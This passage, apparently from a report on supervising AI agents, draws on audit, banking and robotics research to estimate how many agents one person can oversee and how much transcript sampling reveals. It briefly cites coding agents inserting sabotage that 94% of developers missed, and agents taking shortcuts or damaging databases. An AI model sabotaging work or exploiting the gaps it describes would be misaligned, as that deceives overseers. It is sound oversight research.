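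A person can become too accepting of an agent's work without being fond of the agent. Sympathy may still play a part, since Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted the more flattering chatbots. ICAEW also lists a "self-review threat", the danger that an accountant won't properly evaluate their own earlier judgment. An operator who planned a task with her agent faces the same danger when she reviews the result, because some of its mistakes may be hers.

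Lawmakers have gone further than the ethics codes. In 2002, the US cut the time that one partner at an audit firm may lead a client's audit from seven years to five. In 2014, the European Union required many companies, including listed ones, to change audit firms after ten years. A US regulator wanted a similar rule, but Congress blocked it in 2013.

Researchers disagree about whether long relationships make audits worse. Singer and Zhang (2018) point out in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* that most earlier studies found better audits when the auditor had been there longer. But those studies have trouble separating cause from effect. Companies with bad accounts may fall out with their auditors and replace them more often, so new auditors would tend to have the worst clients even if they did excellent work.

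Singer and Zhang studied companies that later had to correct their accounts. They measured how long the auditor had been in place when the error began and how many annual reports the error affected. Compared with errors under medium-tenure auditors, errors lasted about 9.4% less time under short-tenure auditors and 6.4% more under long-tenure ones. Within the first ten years, each additional year of tenure made an error last about 2% longer, or roughly two weeks for an error that would otherwise last two years.

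The study also used the 2002 collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to find new auditors whether their accounts were good or bad. Errors at these companies ended sooner than at similar companies that kept their auditor. This is fairly good evidence that a fresh look helps, although Andersen had been Enron's auditor, and its other clients probably attracted extra scrutiny after that scandal. The method also leaves out errors that nobody found.

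But new auditors can miss things too. Carcello and Nagy (2004) compared companies cited for fraudulent reporting between 1990 and 2001 with companies that were not. They found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's relationship with a client, and found no sign that it became more likely after many years. Their comparison has the cause-and-effect problem that Singer and Zhang describe, but the result makes sense if a new auditor hasn't yet learned what is normal at that company.

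A 2015 study by Bell, Causholli and Knechel found that first-year audits of public companies scored lower than later ones in one large audit firm's own quality reviews. After very long relationships, quality declined for private clients but not for public ones. The University of Kentucky's *Have you kept your auditor too long* attributes this difference to outside forces that disciplined the auditors of public companies even when tenure was long. If so, an auditor can stay close to a client for years without much harm, as long as other people have reason to look at the work.

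In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied thousands of US audits from 2008 to 2014, including 2,385 cases in which the rules forced the lead partner to change, according to CPA Practice Advisor. They found that, on average, quality did not decline over a partner's term and a new partner's fresh look brought little benefit. Audit hours went up after a change, and firms often had the successor shadow the outgoing partner beforehand. Problems were more likely when several members of the team were new at once. Singer and Zhang studied changes of the whole firm, so these results don't really contradict theirs. A new partner at the same firm inherits the files and most of the colleagues, so the change brings less of a fresh look but also loses less knowledge.

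### Loan officers who expect a successor

Besides becoming complacent, an overseer who is close to the work might see a problem and keep quiet about it. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, found this among loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina. Each corporate borrower had one officer, who recommended how much to lend and rated the company's risk from 1 to 5 every month, so she was grading loans she had helped to make. Under the bank's policy, a company would normally get a new officer after three years.

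The 2008 draft by Hertzberg and colleagues covers 100 loan officers and 1,248 companies. It compares each officer's rating with the ratings other banks gave the same company, to separate changes in the officers' reporting from changes in the companies. During the first two years of a relationship, the officer's ratings became more optimistic and less informative. By the end of the second year, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1, after adjustment for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when the officer expected a successor, companies rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default.

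The ratings improved even when the officer ended up keeping the company, so the prospect of a successor was enough. Ratings that a computer calculated from financial data, without the officer's judgment, did not show this pattern.

The officers had good reason to hide bad news. One who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage 15% fewer companies. If her successor exposed the bad news, the damage to her career was two to four times as great. The successor could report it in her first six months without harming her own career, since nobody would blame her for the loan. So the officers seem to have known their borrowers well enough all along, but they shared what they knew with the bank only when another officer was about to examine the loans.

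Rotation can also make oversight worse. In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) studied one-year crop loans at an Indian bank that moved its officers after about three years. The farmers had no accounts or tax records, so officers had to rely on impressions, such as whether a farmer was honest, that their successors couldn't verify. Loans from the last six months before an expected move were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, and loans from the last month were 22% more likely. Bhowal and colleagues think the officers put in less effort because nobody could tell whose fault a default was. But when a farmer had a previous default on record, officers became less likely to lend to that farmer toward the end of their term.

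If a customer-service agent keeps botching refunds, a new operator can find out by reading its transcripts. In that respect, the transcripts are more like the Argentine companies' paperwork than a farmer's reputation. It is harder to check what the previous operator meant by "the usual exceptions", and the previous operator has little reason to write it down properly in her last month.

### When closeness does harm

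The architect doesn't have the loan officers' problem, because she reports to nobody and would only be fooling herself. But a manager who persuaded her company to deploy forty agents, and now reports on them every month, is much like a loan officer in the second year. She may know better than anyone that the agents botch refunds. A reviewer who had no part in the decision has less to lose by saying so, provided he can recognize a botched refund.

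In most of these cases, the problem was how people used their knowledge, not how much they had. The loan officers withheld what they knew, complacent operators stop looking and so don't use what they know, and Yue applied what she knew to an inbox where it no longer held. Knowing an agent well is therefore most dangerous when failures are rare but serious, when the overseer has other work to do and is accountable for the results, and when nobody else checks. The danger grows if the agent's work changes, because its long record then comes from different conditions.

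This conclusion rests mostly on evidence about pilots, auditors and bankers, not people who oversee agents. The audit research also suggests that replacing everyone who knows the work has drawbacks, at least for the first few years. The architect would do better to keep her agent and open the archive now and then, especially in weeks when she is busy and has no specific reason to check.

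## How many agents one person can supervise

The architect has one agent and can give it as much attention as it needs. If she had ten, she would have to decide which one to look at and remember what she had asked it to do, while leaving the other nine alone. A supervisor's span of control is the number of subordinates, human or machine, they can oversee effectively. Writers on management have argued about it for a century, and roboticists have a formula for a closely related number. Their work shows what the number of AI agents one person can supervise depends on, including how well the supervisor knows the agents, but neither group can say what that number is.

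### Counting relationships

Armies had rules of thumb for how many people one person can supervise long before companies did. In 1921, the British general Sir Ian Hamilton put the effective range at three to six, with smaller groups near the top of an organization and larger ones near the bottom. He also described a politician who took charge of munitions, gave seventeen deputies direct access to him and nearly died of overwork.

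Graicunas quotes Hamilton in *Relationship in Organization* (1937, first published in 1933) and tries to explain why the limit is so low. Suppose Tom supervises Dick and Harry. He has a relationship with each, which makes two. Dick and Harry each behave differently when the other is present, so Graicunas adds two group relationships. They also have opinions of each other, which Tom has to keep in mind when they work together without him. These add two more, so Tom has six relationships to manage with only two subordinates.

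With n subordinates, there are n direct relationships, n(n − 1) cross relationships and n(2^(n−1) − 1) group relationships. The total is n(2^(n−1) + n − 1), or 44 for four subordinates, 100 for five, 222 for six and 24,708 for twelve. Adding a fifth subordinate increases the staff by 25% and the number of relationships by 127%. Graicunas concluded that managers should supervise at most five people, and probably only four, except in routine work.

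Graicunas assumed that limit rather than deriving it from the formula. He supposed that one supervisor can watch 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the numbers that four subordinates create. If he had chosen 20 and 75, the limit would have been five. He also conceded that nobody can weigh one type of relationship against another. A count of relationships doesn't measure work, because two subordinates who never meet add almost nothing to a supervisor's workload, while one subordinate with a difficult project may take a whole afternoon.

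His exception for routine work is more useful than the formula. When one person's job doesn't affect another's, the cross and group relationships hardly matter, so a manager can supervise more people. His example is a British general in the First World War who had six direct subordinates, three of whom commanded infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with each other. Likewise, one person can supervise more agents if they sort separate inboxes than if they edit the same program, where they can easily undo each other's work.

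Gittell's *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance* (2001) combined staff surveys, archival records and qualitative data from several airline sites. She found that small spans improved performance because, in small groups, people who shared a supervisor coordinated better with each other. At American Airlines, supervisors had little contact with individual workers and few chances to watch the work, and arm's-length performance measures tended to replace that contact. Their position was much like that of someone who knows a fleet of agents only through a dashboard. Southwest gave its supervisors much smaller groups. Airlines differ in many other ways, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the span itself.

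### Fan-out

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood use time to estimate how many robots one person can keep working at once, a number they call fan-out. They divide activity time (how long a robot keeps making progress after a command) by interaction time (how long the person needs to deal with it). A car needs its driver's attention nearly all the time it is moving, so nobody can drive two at once. A factory robot may take a day to set up and then run for months, so one person can look after many.

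Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling that robot's goals and problems, working out what to do, and giving the command. Someone who already knows the robot should need less time for every step except the last.

In one experiment, eight people raced to find ten targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots each. Everyone used the same controls, but the robots differed in ability. People kept an average of 1.46 robots going at once when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.94 when they bounced off obstacles, and 5.11 when they planned a route around them. The average for robots that planned reached 9.09 in mazes with fewer obstacles. Fan-out, the number of robots a person keeps going at once, therefore reflects the robots and their setting at least as much as the person.

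Olsen and Wood's first method of prediction failed. They had measured how long each robot could run by itself before it reached its goal or got stuck, but in practice people left the robots alone for much less time. People stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming, and they set shorter goals when they didn't trust the robot to solve small problems, so how long someone can ignore a robot depends partly on what that person believes about it.

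*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses a slightly different formula. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and IT is interaction time. The largest number of robots one person can manage is N = NT/IT + 1. While one robot works unattended, the person has time to deal with NT/IT others, and the 1 counts the unattended robot. The paper presents this as an upper limit for identical robots whose jobs don't depend on each other.

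Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent can work for 20 minutes unaided and then needs 4 minutes of attention. One person can supervise 20/4 + 1 = 6 such agents. She spends four minutes on each in turn and gets back to the first just as its 20 minutes run out. A supervisor who doesn't know the agents may need 10 minutes each time, because he has to work out what the agent was doing and why. He can then supervise only 20/10 + 1 = 3. At those rates, a company with 1,000 agents would need 167 supervisors who know them or 334 who don't.

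Familiarity can also change the neglect time. A nervous newcomer who checks on each agent after 10 minutes instead of 20 can manage only three agents, even if each visit takes just four minutes. Someone who has watched the agents for months may know that they can safely run unattended for 40 minutes.

The formula also gives a higher number when the supervisor is careless. By its calculation, a complacent supervisor who glances at each agent for one minute can manage 21 of them, but it doesn't measure what she misses.

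### Busy agents and supervised agents

Neglect time makes sense for robots in a maze because anyone can see when a robot has stopped. Crandall and colleagues found that after 30 seconds without attention, simulated robots that followed a list of waypoints still worked at about 40% of their capacity, while robots that needed more frequent directions had almost stopped making progress. But an AI agent can work at full speed for 20 minutes on the wrong thing. The fruit-fly lab's agent never slowed down, so a supervisor could not have relied on a slowdown to know when to step in.

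Fan-out is therefore the number of agents that one person can keep busy. The number whose failures she would notice may be far smaller, and it would be less than one if she had to read everything the agents write. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that write 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word), while an average adult reads about five. An agent that never paused would write six to nine times as fast as its supervisor could read. The paper also cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted.

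### Waiting and switching

The formula can overestimate even the number of agents one person can keep busy, because if two agents need help at the same moment, one has to wait. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) examines a version that adds waiting time (WT) to interaction time, so that N = NT/(IT + WT) + 1. If the agents in the illustration wait an average of four minutes for their supervisor, N falls from 6 to 20/8 + 1 = 3.5.

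Crandall and Cummings compared several such formulas with the performance of 12 people, who each ran teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. In eight-minute missions, the robots fetched objects from a maze that blew up at the end, destroying any robots still inside. People scored a point for each object collected and lost one for each robot destroyed. They collected more objects as their teams grew to six robots, but hardly any more with eight. They lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. The most effective teams had between four and six robots. As the teams grew, people also became worse at choosing which robot to help next.

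None of the formulas reliably predicted how many robots one person could supervise. The simple formula gave different answers depending on how many robots people had when the researchers measured neglect time. People with only two robots fussed over them and kept changing their routes, which shortened the measured neglect time and made it look as if they couldn't handle more. The formula was about right when the researchers measured people with six or eight robots. The version with waiting time was more consistent, but its predictions were too low.

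People sometimes do better than the formulas predict. In the earlier study by Crandall and colleagues, some people in the most complex mazes finished well ahead of the prediction. They spread their robots across the maze and waited for a target to appear near one of them. They ignored any robot with no target nearby and worked with the others. This was a sensible way to finish sooner, but it left some of the robots unsupervised.

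In other experiments, performance did fall short of the theory. *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, treated broken robots as a queue waiting for the operator. According to queueing theory, an operator who always does the shortest repair first will fix the most robots. Thirty people each supervised eight simulated search-and-rescue robots, whose faults took different amounts of time to fix. One display listed every broken robot and let the operator choose. Another showed only the robot with the quickest repair, and a third showed only the one that had waited longest.

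Operators fixed an average of 17.8 breakdowns when they could choose which to repair, 17 when the system sent them to the quickest repair and 15.7 when it sent them to the oldest. The difference between 17.8 and 17 could easily be due to chance, but the theory predicted that the quickest-first display would do clearly better. But operators who could choose overlooked more of the victims they were searching for and found the work more frustrating.

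Lewis and colleagues suggest that people lose efficiency when they can't choose which robot to switch to, because they have to work out the situation again at each one. This is a modest reason for a company to show supervisors the whole queue of agents waiting for help. A supervisor could then take two problems from the same project in a row, or pick an agent whose task she still remembers.

### Developers with several coding agents

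The best evidence about AI agents comes from Long and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research. In June 2026, they interviewed 14 people experienced in running several coding agents at once. Eight of them usually ran three. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, although one also described handing small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud.

Their habits fit Graicunas's exception for work that doesn't overlap. Eleven of the 14 divided their code and tasks so that the agents wouldn't touch each other's output. One had found that when agents worked on overlapping parts of a project, reconciling their work took longer than doing the jobs one after another. Another would switch to a second window and, on returning to the first, be unable to remember or even find the original instructions. These people had assigned every task themselves, so a person can lose track of even a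 handful of agents she instructed herself.

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that works out which tasks can run side by side, keeps a record of each session, and shows all the agents on a dashboard that flags any that have finished, got stuck or asked a question. In August, 16 developers tried it. They all used coding agents regularly, but 15 considered themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at running several at once. Each developer had up to 20 minutes to work on six programming tasks with ParallelPilot, and the same time limit for six similar tasks without it. The researchers varied whether developers used the tool first or second, and which project they used it on.

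With ParallelPilot, people completed an average of 5.69 tasks, compared with 4.19 without it, and their rate of work rose by 63%. They had 3.25 agents running at the busiest moment, up from 2.31. On a seven-point scale, their rating of how well they noticed when an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.63 to 6.19, and the mental effort of tracking the agents fell from 4.63 to 2.75. They expected to be comfortable with four agents in future if they had the tool, and with two or three without it.

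But their rating of how in control they felt rose only from 3.94 to 4.31, and their rating of how well their interventions redirected the agent rose only from 3.94 to 4.13. Both changes could have been chance. Nine of the 16 participants found the agents' output no easier or harder to verify. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest improvement. It also couldn't show whether oversight became better or worse, because participants didn't have to review the code and the researchers didn't measure how accurately they could have checked it.

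Without ParallelPilot, participants had to check each window and piece together what the agent was doing, and two said this had helped them remember it. With the tool, they did this less often. One described "giving up my internal representation", and another became less inclined to ask follow-up questions and inspect the work in depth. Long and colleagues conclude that an automatic overview can keep people aware of progress without preserving the detailed familiarity they need to step in. ParallelPilot let people run about one more agent at once, perhaps partly by reducing what they knew about each one.

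The bookkeeping that ParallelPilot removed was tedious, though, and participants were glad to be rid of it. Fourteen of the 16 preferred working with ParallelPilot. One of the other two was "scared of giving up control" and noticed they were thinking less hard.

### Sharing supervisors

A company can have a group of supervisors share all its agents instead of assigning each agent to one supervisor. Whoever is free helps the next agent that needs it. Call centers work this way, and so does remote assistance for robotaxis, where a person helps when the car's software can't resolve a situation.

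The number of cars per remote assistant can easily overstate how much one person supervises. Suppose each car requests two minutes of help every two hours. One assistant could in theory serve 60 cars, but she would see only one at a time, after it had requested help. If a car made a mistake without requesting help, she wouldn't know. A company that expected the same ratio from its office agents would be assuming that the agents can detect when they need help.

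Sharing agents between supervisors reduces waiting. In the simplest textbook queue, an agent whose only supervisor is busy half the time has to wait half the times it needs help. If two such supervisors share their agents, that falls to a third. Sharing also means that agents still have a supervisor when one is on holiday or resigns, and it gives each agent new supervisors, which the audit research suggests can sometimes help.

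However, supervisors who share agents know each one less well. If ten supervisors share 60 agents and each takes whichever agent needs help next, an agent returns to the same person about one time in ten. By then that person will have dealt with dozens of other problems and will probably have to start from the log. In the earlier illustration, ten supervisors who knew their agents could manage 60. If sharing left them unfamiliar with every agent, so that each visit took ten minutes, they could manage only 30, however efficiently they divided the queue.

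Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, tested shared supervision with 48 people, 16 working alone and 32 in pairs. Participants used six simulated robots to search buildings for bombs, and some also had eight robots that cleared mines outdoors. In 20 minutes of the simpler task, people working alone found an average of five bombs and pairs found about seven. In the task with mines, people working alone cleared 28 mines and pairs cleared 30.5, so the second person added very little.

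Whetten and colleagues explain this by the work running out. Task saturation means that a job can't use any more robots, however many people are free to direct them. There were only five buildings to search, for example. Task diffusion means that the remaining work becomes harder and less important as a job goes on. Most of the mines were near the entrances, where they blocked the other robots and people had been told to look for them. The rest were scattered around and mattered less. (The term has nothing to do with people leaving a problem for someone else to deal with, although that could also happen in a shared queue.)

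Working in pairs did reduce each person's workload, though. Each person in a pair directed more than a third fewer robots than someone working alone. In the harder task, they also answered 42% more of a simulated commander's questions and reported much less mental strain. Whetten and colleagues call this spare capacity. In their computer model, two operators with five robots each did better than one operator with ten, even if communicating with each other reduced their performance by 20%. For oversight, spare capacity may matter more than extra output, because it gives a supervisor time to look at an agent that hasn't asked for anything.

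Pairs also cleared more mines when one person specialized in the mine-clearing robots. The correlation was 0.89, but this is partly a result of how Whetten and colleagues measured specialization. They counted how many more of these robots one partner ran than the other, so a pair that hardly used them would score low on specialization and also clear few mines. Still, a company could divide its shared agents by type of work, so that each supervisor sees the same ones more often.

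These experiments also show that a claim like "one person can run fifty agents" is incomplete without details of the work and the supervision. It might be true of agents that do separate, routine jobs and stop when they are unsure, but badly wrong for agents that rewrite the same program. To support the number, a vendor would need a study that reports the kind of work, how long the agents ran unattended, how much attention each one got, and what share of each agent's failures the supervisor caught.

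### Coaching and motivation

One could object that research on human managers doesn't apply to supervising agents, because agents don't need coaching, encouragement or help with their careers. If those things take up most of a manager's day, one person should be able to supervise far more agents than employees.

The old limit of five or six doesn't carry over to agents, as the objection says. Agents have no rivalries or hurt feelings, so much of what Graicunas counted disappears. But the objection assumes that human spans are small mainly because people need coaching and motivation. Graicunas thought the main difficulty was overlapping work, which agents have too. Agents also need something like coaching, such as the architect's correction about the planning bulletin. The big difference is that a company can copy a correction to every agent with the same job, which no manager can do with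 employees.

A manager can leave a good employee alone for a week partly because the employee says when a task is too difficult, remembers what went wrong last month and worries about getting fired. An agent that doesn't report its own confusion needs more checking, even if it needs no encouragement. One engineering manager in the interviews by Long and colleagues supervised agents much like junior staff, checking whether each one was approaching its task sensibly as well as whether it was making progress. These checks take time and knowledge for every agent. Depending on the work, a person might be able to supervise hundreds of agents, or fewer agents than they could people.

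### The requisite variety argument

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) go much further in the other direction in *The CASE Framework*, arguing that human oversight of agents without technical aids "fails mathematically, not managerially". They use the law of requisite variety from cybernetics, the study of control and communication. Under this law, a regulator can keep something within bounds only if it has enough different responses for the disturbances it faces. A heater can keep a room at 20 degrees in winter but not in a heat wave, because it can't cool the room.

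According to Telukunta and colleagues, the variety of agents' behavior grows combinatorially as a company adds agents, tools and autonomy, while the variety a human mind can handle is fixed, so at some point the agents must overwhelm any unaided supervisor. Oversight works only if V_human × G ≥ V_agents, where V is variety and G is the gain from aids such as automatic triage, summaries and rules that send only exceptions to a person.

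They also state the condition in terms of information, as H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O). Here H(A) is how unpredictable the agents' behavior is, H(O) is the variety of the overseer's responses, and H(A|O) is how unpredictable the agents remain to somebody who knows those responses. But this condition always holds, so it can't show that unaided oversight fails. The right-hand side is the information that the agents' behavior and the overseer's responses have in common, which can't exceed H(O). Even a sleeping overseer meets the condition. Her responses never vary, so H(O) is zero, and they reveal nothing about the agents, so H(A|O) equals H(A) and the right-hand side is zero too.

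Whether the version with V and G fails depends on its two assumptions. The first is combinatorial growth. If each of six agents can do ten things, together they have a million combinations, but a supervisor has to think about the combinations only if the agents affect each other. If each agent has its own inbox, she can check them one at a time, and six agents are about six times as much work as one. She will still run out of time at some point, but the fan-out formula already covers that.

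Human variety isn't fixed, because people learn. In the game by Bansal and colleagues, the player who worked out that color was irrelevant then had far fewer cases to tell apart. Many different failures can also call for the same response. There may be many ways to delete a database by mistake, but a supervisor who spots any of them in time only has to press stop. The hard part is spotting them, and having more possible responses wouldn't help with that.

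A company that wanted to apply the inequality would also have to measure variety and gain, and it is hard to see what the units would be. Telukunta and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that automatic deployment works against oversight. The easier a company makes it to launch agents, the sooner it has more of them than its people can supervise. This is true even without the inequality, because an employee may be able to set up an agent in a few minutes, but its supervisor needs to see weeks or months of its work to learn how it goes wrong.

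## Checking a sample of the work

A company that can't give every agent a supervisor who knows it can still have people read a sample of the agents' runs. How much the sample reveals depends on which runs the company picks, how many it picks, how rare failures are, and whether readers recognize them.

Suppose a company has 500 agents that each do 20 runs a day, for a daily total of 10,000. One run in 10,000 goes badly wrong, or about one a day. The company's reviewers read 200 transcripts a day. At five minutes each, that takes almost 17 hours, or a full day's work for two people.

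### Choosing which runs to read

In random sampling, every run has the same chance of selection. The sample is representative of the whole fleet and can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. But reviewers spend most of their time on whatever the agents do most. If only 100 of the 10,000 daily runs can delete customer records, a random sample of 200 will include about two of them.

Stratified sampling divides the runs into groups, such as types of task, and takes a set number from each. The company could read 50 of the runs that can delete records and 150 of the others, so that the small group is always included. But the groups have to reflect differences that matter. Sorting runs by department won't help much if failures depend on task length.

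In risk-based sampling, reviewers read the runs that seem most likely to go wrong, or that would do the most damage if they did. Suppose the company reads all 100 runs that can delete records and a random 100 of the other 9,900. If only runs that can delete records go badly wrong, reviewers read every bad run, while a random sample of 200 from all the runs would have only a 2% chance of including any given one. If the bad runs are all among the other 9,900, that chance falls from 2% to about 1%. The company loses little by guessing wrong here, but only because the risky group is small enough to read in full.

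The results of a risk-based sample can mislead anyone who treats it as typical. Suppose the reviewers find two bad runs, both among the 100 that can delete records. Two out of 200 is 1%. But the company read all of its risky runs and only one in 99 of the others, so its best estimate is two bad runs in 10,000, or 0.02%. Statisticians get this estimate by weighting each transcript by the number of runs it stands for, which is 1 for a risky run and 99 for any other. The estimate is right on average but can vary widely from sample to sample. Finding one bad run among the others as well would have raised it from 2 bad runs to 101.

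Some research on agent failures also uses targeted samples. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) picked 150 coding tasks from a pool of 1,236, in three rounds of 50. The first round covered the types of security weakness in proportion, and the second targeted failures that had recurred or looked ambiguous in the first. The study confirmed 170 silent failures, but it chose tasks to cover the different patterns of failure, so a company can't use that count to estimate how often such failures happen.

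An auditor can also check only selected actions within a run. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026), a model used 69% fewer tokens when it audited selected actions instead of all of them, but it detected 72.8% of harmful runs instead of 81.5%.

### The chance of meeting a bad run

If a share p of all runs are bad, a run picked at random is fine with probability 1 − p. If runs go wrong independently of each other, n of them are all fine with probability (1 − p)^n, so a sample of n runs includes at least one bad run with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

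For the company, p is 1/10,000 and n is 200, so the chance that a day's sample includes a bad run is 1 − 0.9999^200, or about 2%. The reviewers wait 50 days on average to come across one, and by then the company has had about 50. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, (1 − p)^n has to fall to 0.05, which takes about 30,000 transcripts. The agents produce that many in three days, and the reviewers would need 150 days to read them at their usual pace.

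Reviewers also have to recognize a bad run when they read it. If they recognize a fraction s of bad runs, each transcript has probability p × s of being a bad run that they catch, and the chance of catching at least one in n transcripts becomes 1 − (1 − ps)^n. Reviewers who recognize half of bad runs need about 60,000 transcripts. The table gives the number of transcripts needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad run.

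| Share of runs that are bad | Reader recognizes all | Recognizes 80% | Recognizes half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 3,700 | about 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 37,000 | about 60,000 |

Some transcripts, like the Magentic-One log, take far longer than five minutes to read. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a study of how well models diagnose and oversee failing agents, 62 failed runs averaged 66 steps and 14,347 tokens. At the reading speed that Long and colleagues cite, about five tokens a second, a run of average length would take 48 minutes to read, and 30,000 of them would take roughly 24,000 hours. Failed runs may be longer than ordinary ones, but a reviewer looking for failures can't skip the long ones.

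### What a clean sample rules out

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate when reviewers have read n transcripts and found nothing wrong. The usual limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n clean transcripts, reviewers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

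If reviewers read 200 randomly chosen transcripts and find no bad runs, they can be 95% confident that at most about 1.5% of all runs are bad. For a company whose agents complete 10,000 runs a day, that could still mean 150 bad runs a day, even if there is actually only one. If the reviewers recognize only half of the bad runs they read, the 1.5% limit doubles to 3%.

The rule of three is a poor approximation for very small samples. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, uses the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After five clean results, the exact limit is 45%, while the rule of three gives 60%. After 60 clean results, the two nearly agree, at 4.9% and 5%.

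Khurdi mainly examines the related mistake of testing an agent once on each task and treating a clean result as a pass. He ran nine models on 20 simulated customer-service and IT tasks, for a total of 2,128 runs, and checked for damage by comparing the database before and after each run. No model caused damage on every run of a task. Among the 13 pairings of model and task that produced damage in his development set, a single run was clean 80% of the time. The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. An auditor who ran that task four times would have about an even chance of seeing no damage, and would need about 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing any. Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage fairly often, so his rates don't show how often deployed agents cause it.

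Forecasting rare failures may avoid the need to read tens of thousands of transcripts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a bad response, whereas an ordinary test records only whether it did. They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts to a much larger number of uses. This often worked, though the forecasts depend heavily on the few riskiest prompts in the sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecasts risk on unseen prompts from estimates for each prompt in a test set. These methods are harder to apply to an agent's run than to a single response, because a run may take an hour and change things that somebody then has to restore.

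### Sample sizes and sampling advice

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculated how many transcripts people need to read to check a benchmark, a standard test for agents, for flaws such as an answer left where the agent could find it. Ruling out a flaw rate of 5% or more takes 59 transcripts with no flaws found if the reader recognizes every flaw, about 75 if the reader recognizes 80% of them, and about 120 at 50%. They assumed that people recognize 80% of flaws and automated scanners 50%, and that somebody checks each suspected flaw, so that no false alarms remain.

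A benchmark can still be useful with a few flawed transcripts, so a 5% limit is sensible there, though Mohl and colleagues call it arbitrary. At that rate, the company with 10,000 runs a day would have 500 flawed runs every day.

If the reviewers find flaws, the next task is to measure how common those flaws are. Mohl and colleagues recommend reading about 200 transcripts for this, which estimates the rate to within 5 percentage points if it is below 10%, and to within about 8 points if it is around 40%. That is accurate enough for an agent that often botches refunds, but a sample of this size would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs.

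The detection rate is the hardest number to measure, because only confirmed bad runs provide evidence about it. Mohl and colleagues want about 100 of them. If 10% of runs are flawed, finding that many requires screening about 1,000 transcripts. If 1 in 10,000 is flawed, it requires screening a million, which is everything the company's agents do in 100 days. So the company will probably never learn how well its reviewers recognize its rarest failures.

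Mohl and colleagues had trouble estimating detection rates even for their more common flaws. In each benchmark, they aimed to check 25 transcripts that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it hadn't, and they weighted the results to correct for this selection. They confirmed 62 cases of one flaw but only ten of another, for which their better scanner's estimated detection rate was 74%, with a range from 42% to 100%. They also planted artificial flaws while developing the scanners, but the ones that the scanners almost always caught were much less realistic than natural flaws.

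*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests reading some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others, to cover more transcripts. The sample should include short and long runs, and both successes and failures. It should also include a higher proportion of rare but critical cases than occurs in normal use. If 5% of a chatbot's conversations involve a mental health crisis, for example, those should make up more than 5% of the sample. For agents, the paper recommends looking at runs that hit errors, runs that nearly reached their step limit, and runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. If a scanner has flagged some runs, people should also read some that it passed, to learn what it misses.

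Some of this advice gives reviewers who don't know an agent a rough version of what its operator knows. The architect would notice if her agent sorted sixty emails in two steps, because she knows how long the job takes. A rule about suspiciously short runs lets a reviewer without that knowledge notice the same thing. However, the guide collects current practice, and Dubois and colleagues didn't test whether reviewers who follow it find more failures.

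### Runs that fail together

These calculations assume that runs fail independently, but agents that share a model, instructions or a type of task often fail together. Khurdi measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if two runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if runs of the same task always turn out the same. Across 100 pairings of model and task, it was 0.21. If the company's 200 transcripts were ten runs from each of 20 such tasks, they would be worth only about 69 independent ones by a standard formula, and the limit after a clean sample would be over 4% instead of 1.5%. The company would do better to read one run from each of 200 agents with different work.

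Mohl and colleagues suggest that their calculations may be too cautious when tasks resemble each other. Similar tasks normally make such calculations not cautious enough, because ten similar transcripts contain less information than ten different ones.

Failures that occur together are also easier to find. If an update makes 5% of all runs go wrong, a random sample of 200 will include about ten of them, and the chance of missing them all is less than 1 in 28,000. A modest daily sample is therefore a good way to detect common failures, though it usually misses rare ones.

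### Reviewing brokers' messages

US brokerage firms have supervised people by sampling their work for decades. They once had to review all of their brokers' correspondence about soliciting or carrying out trades, according to *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. Email made that impractical, and a 1998 rule change let firms design review procedures that suited their business.

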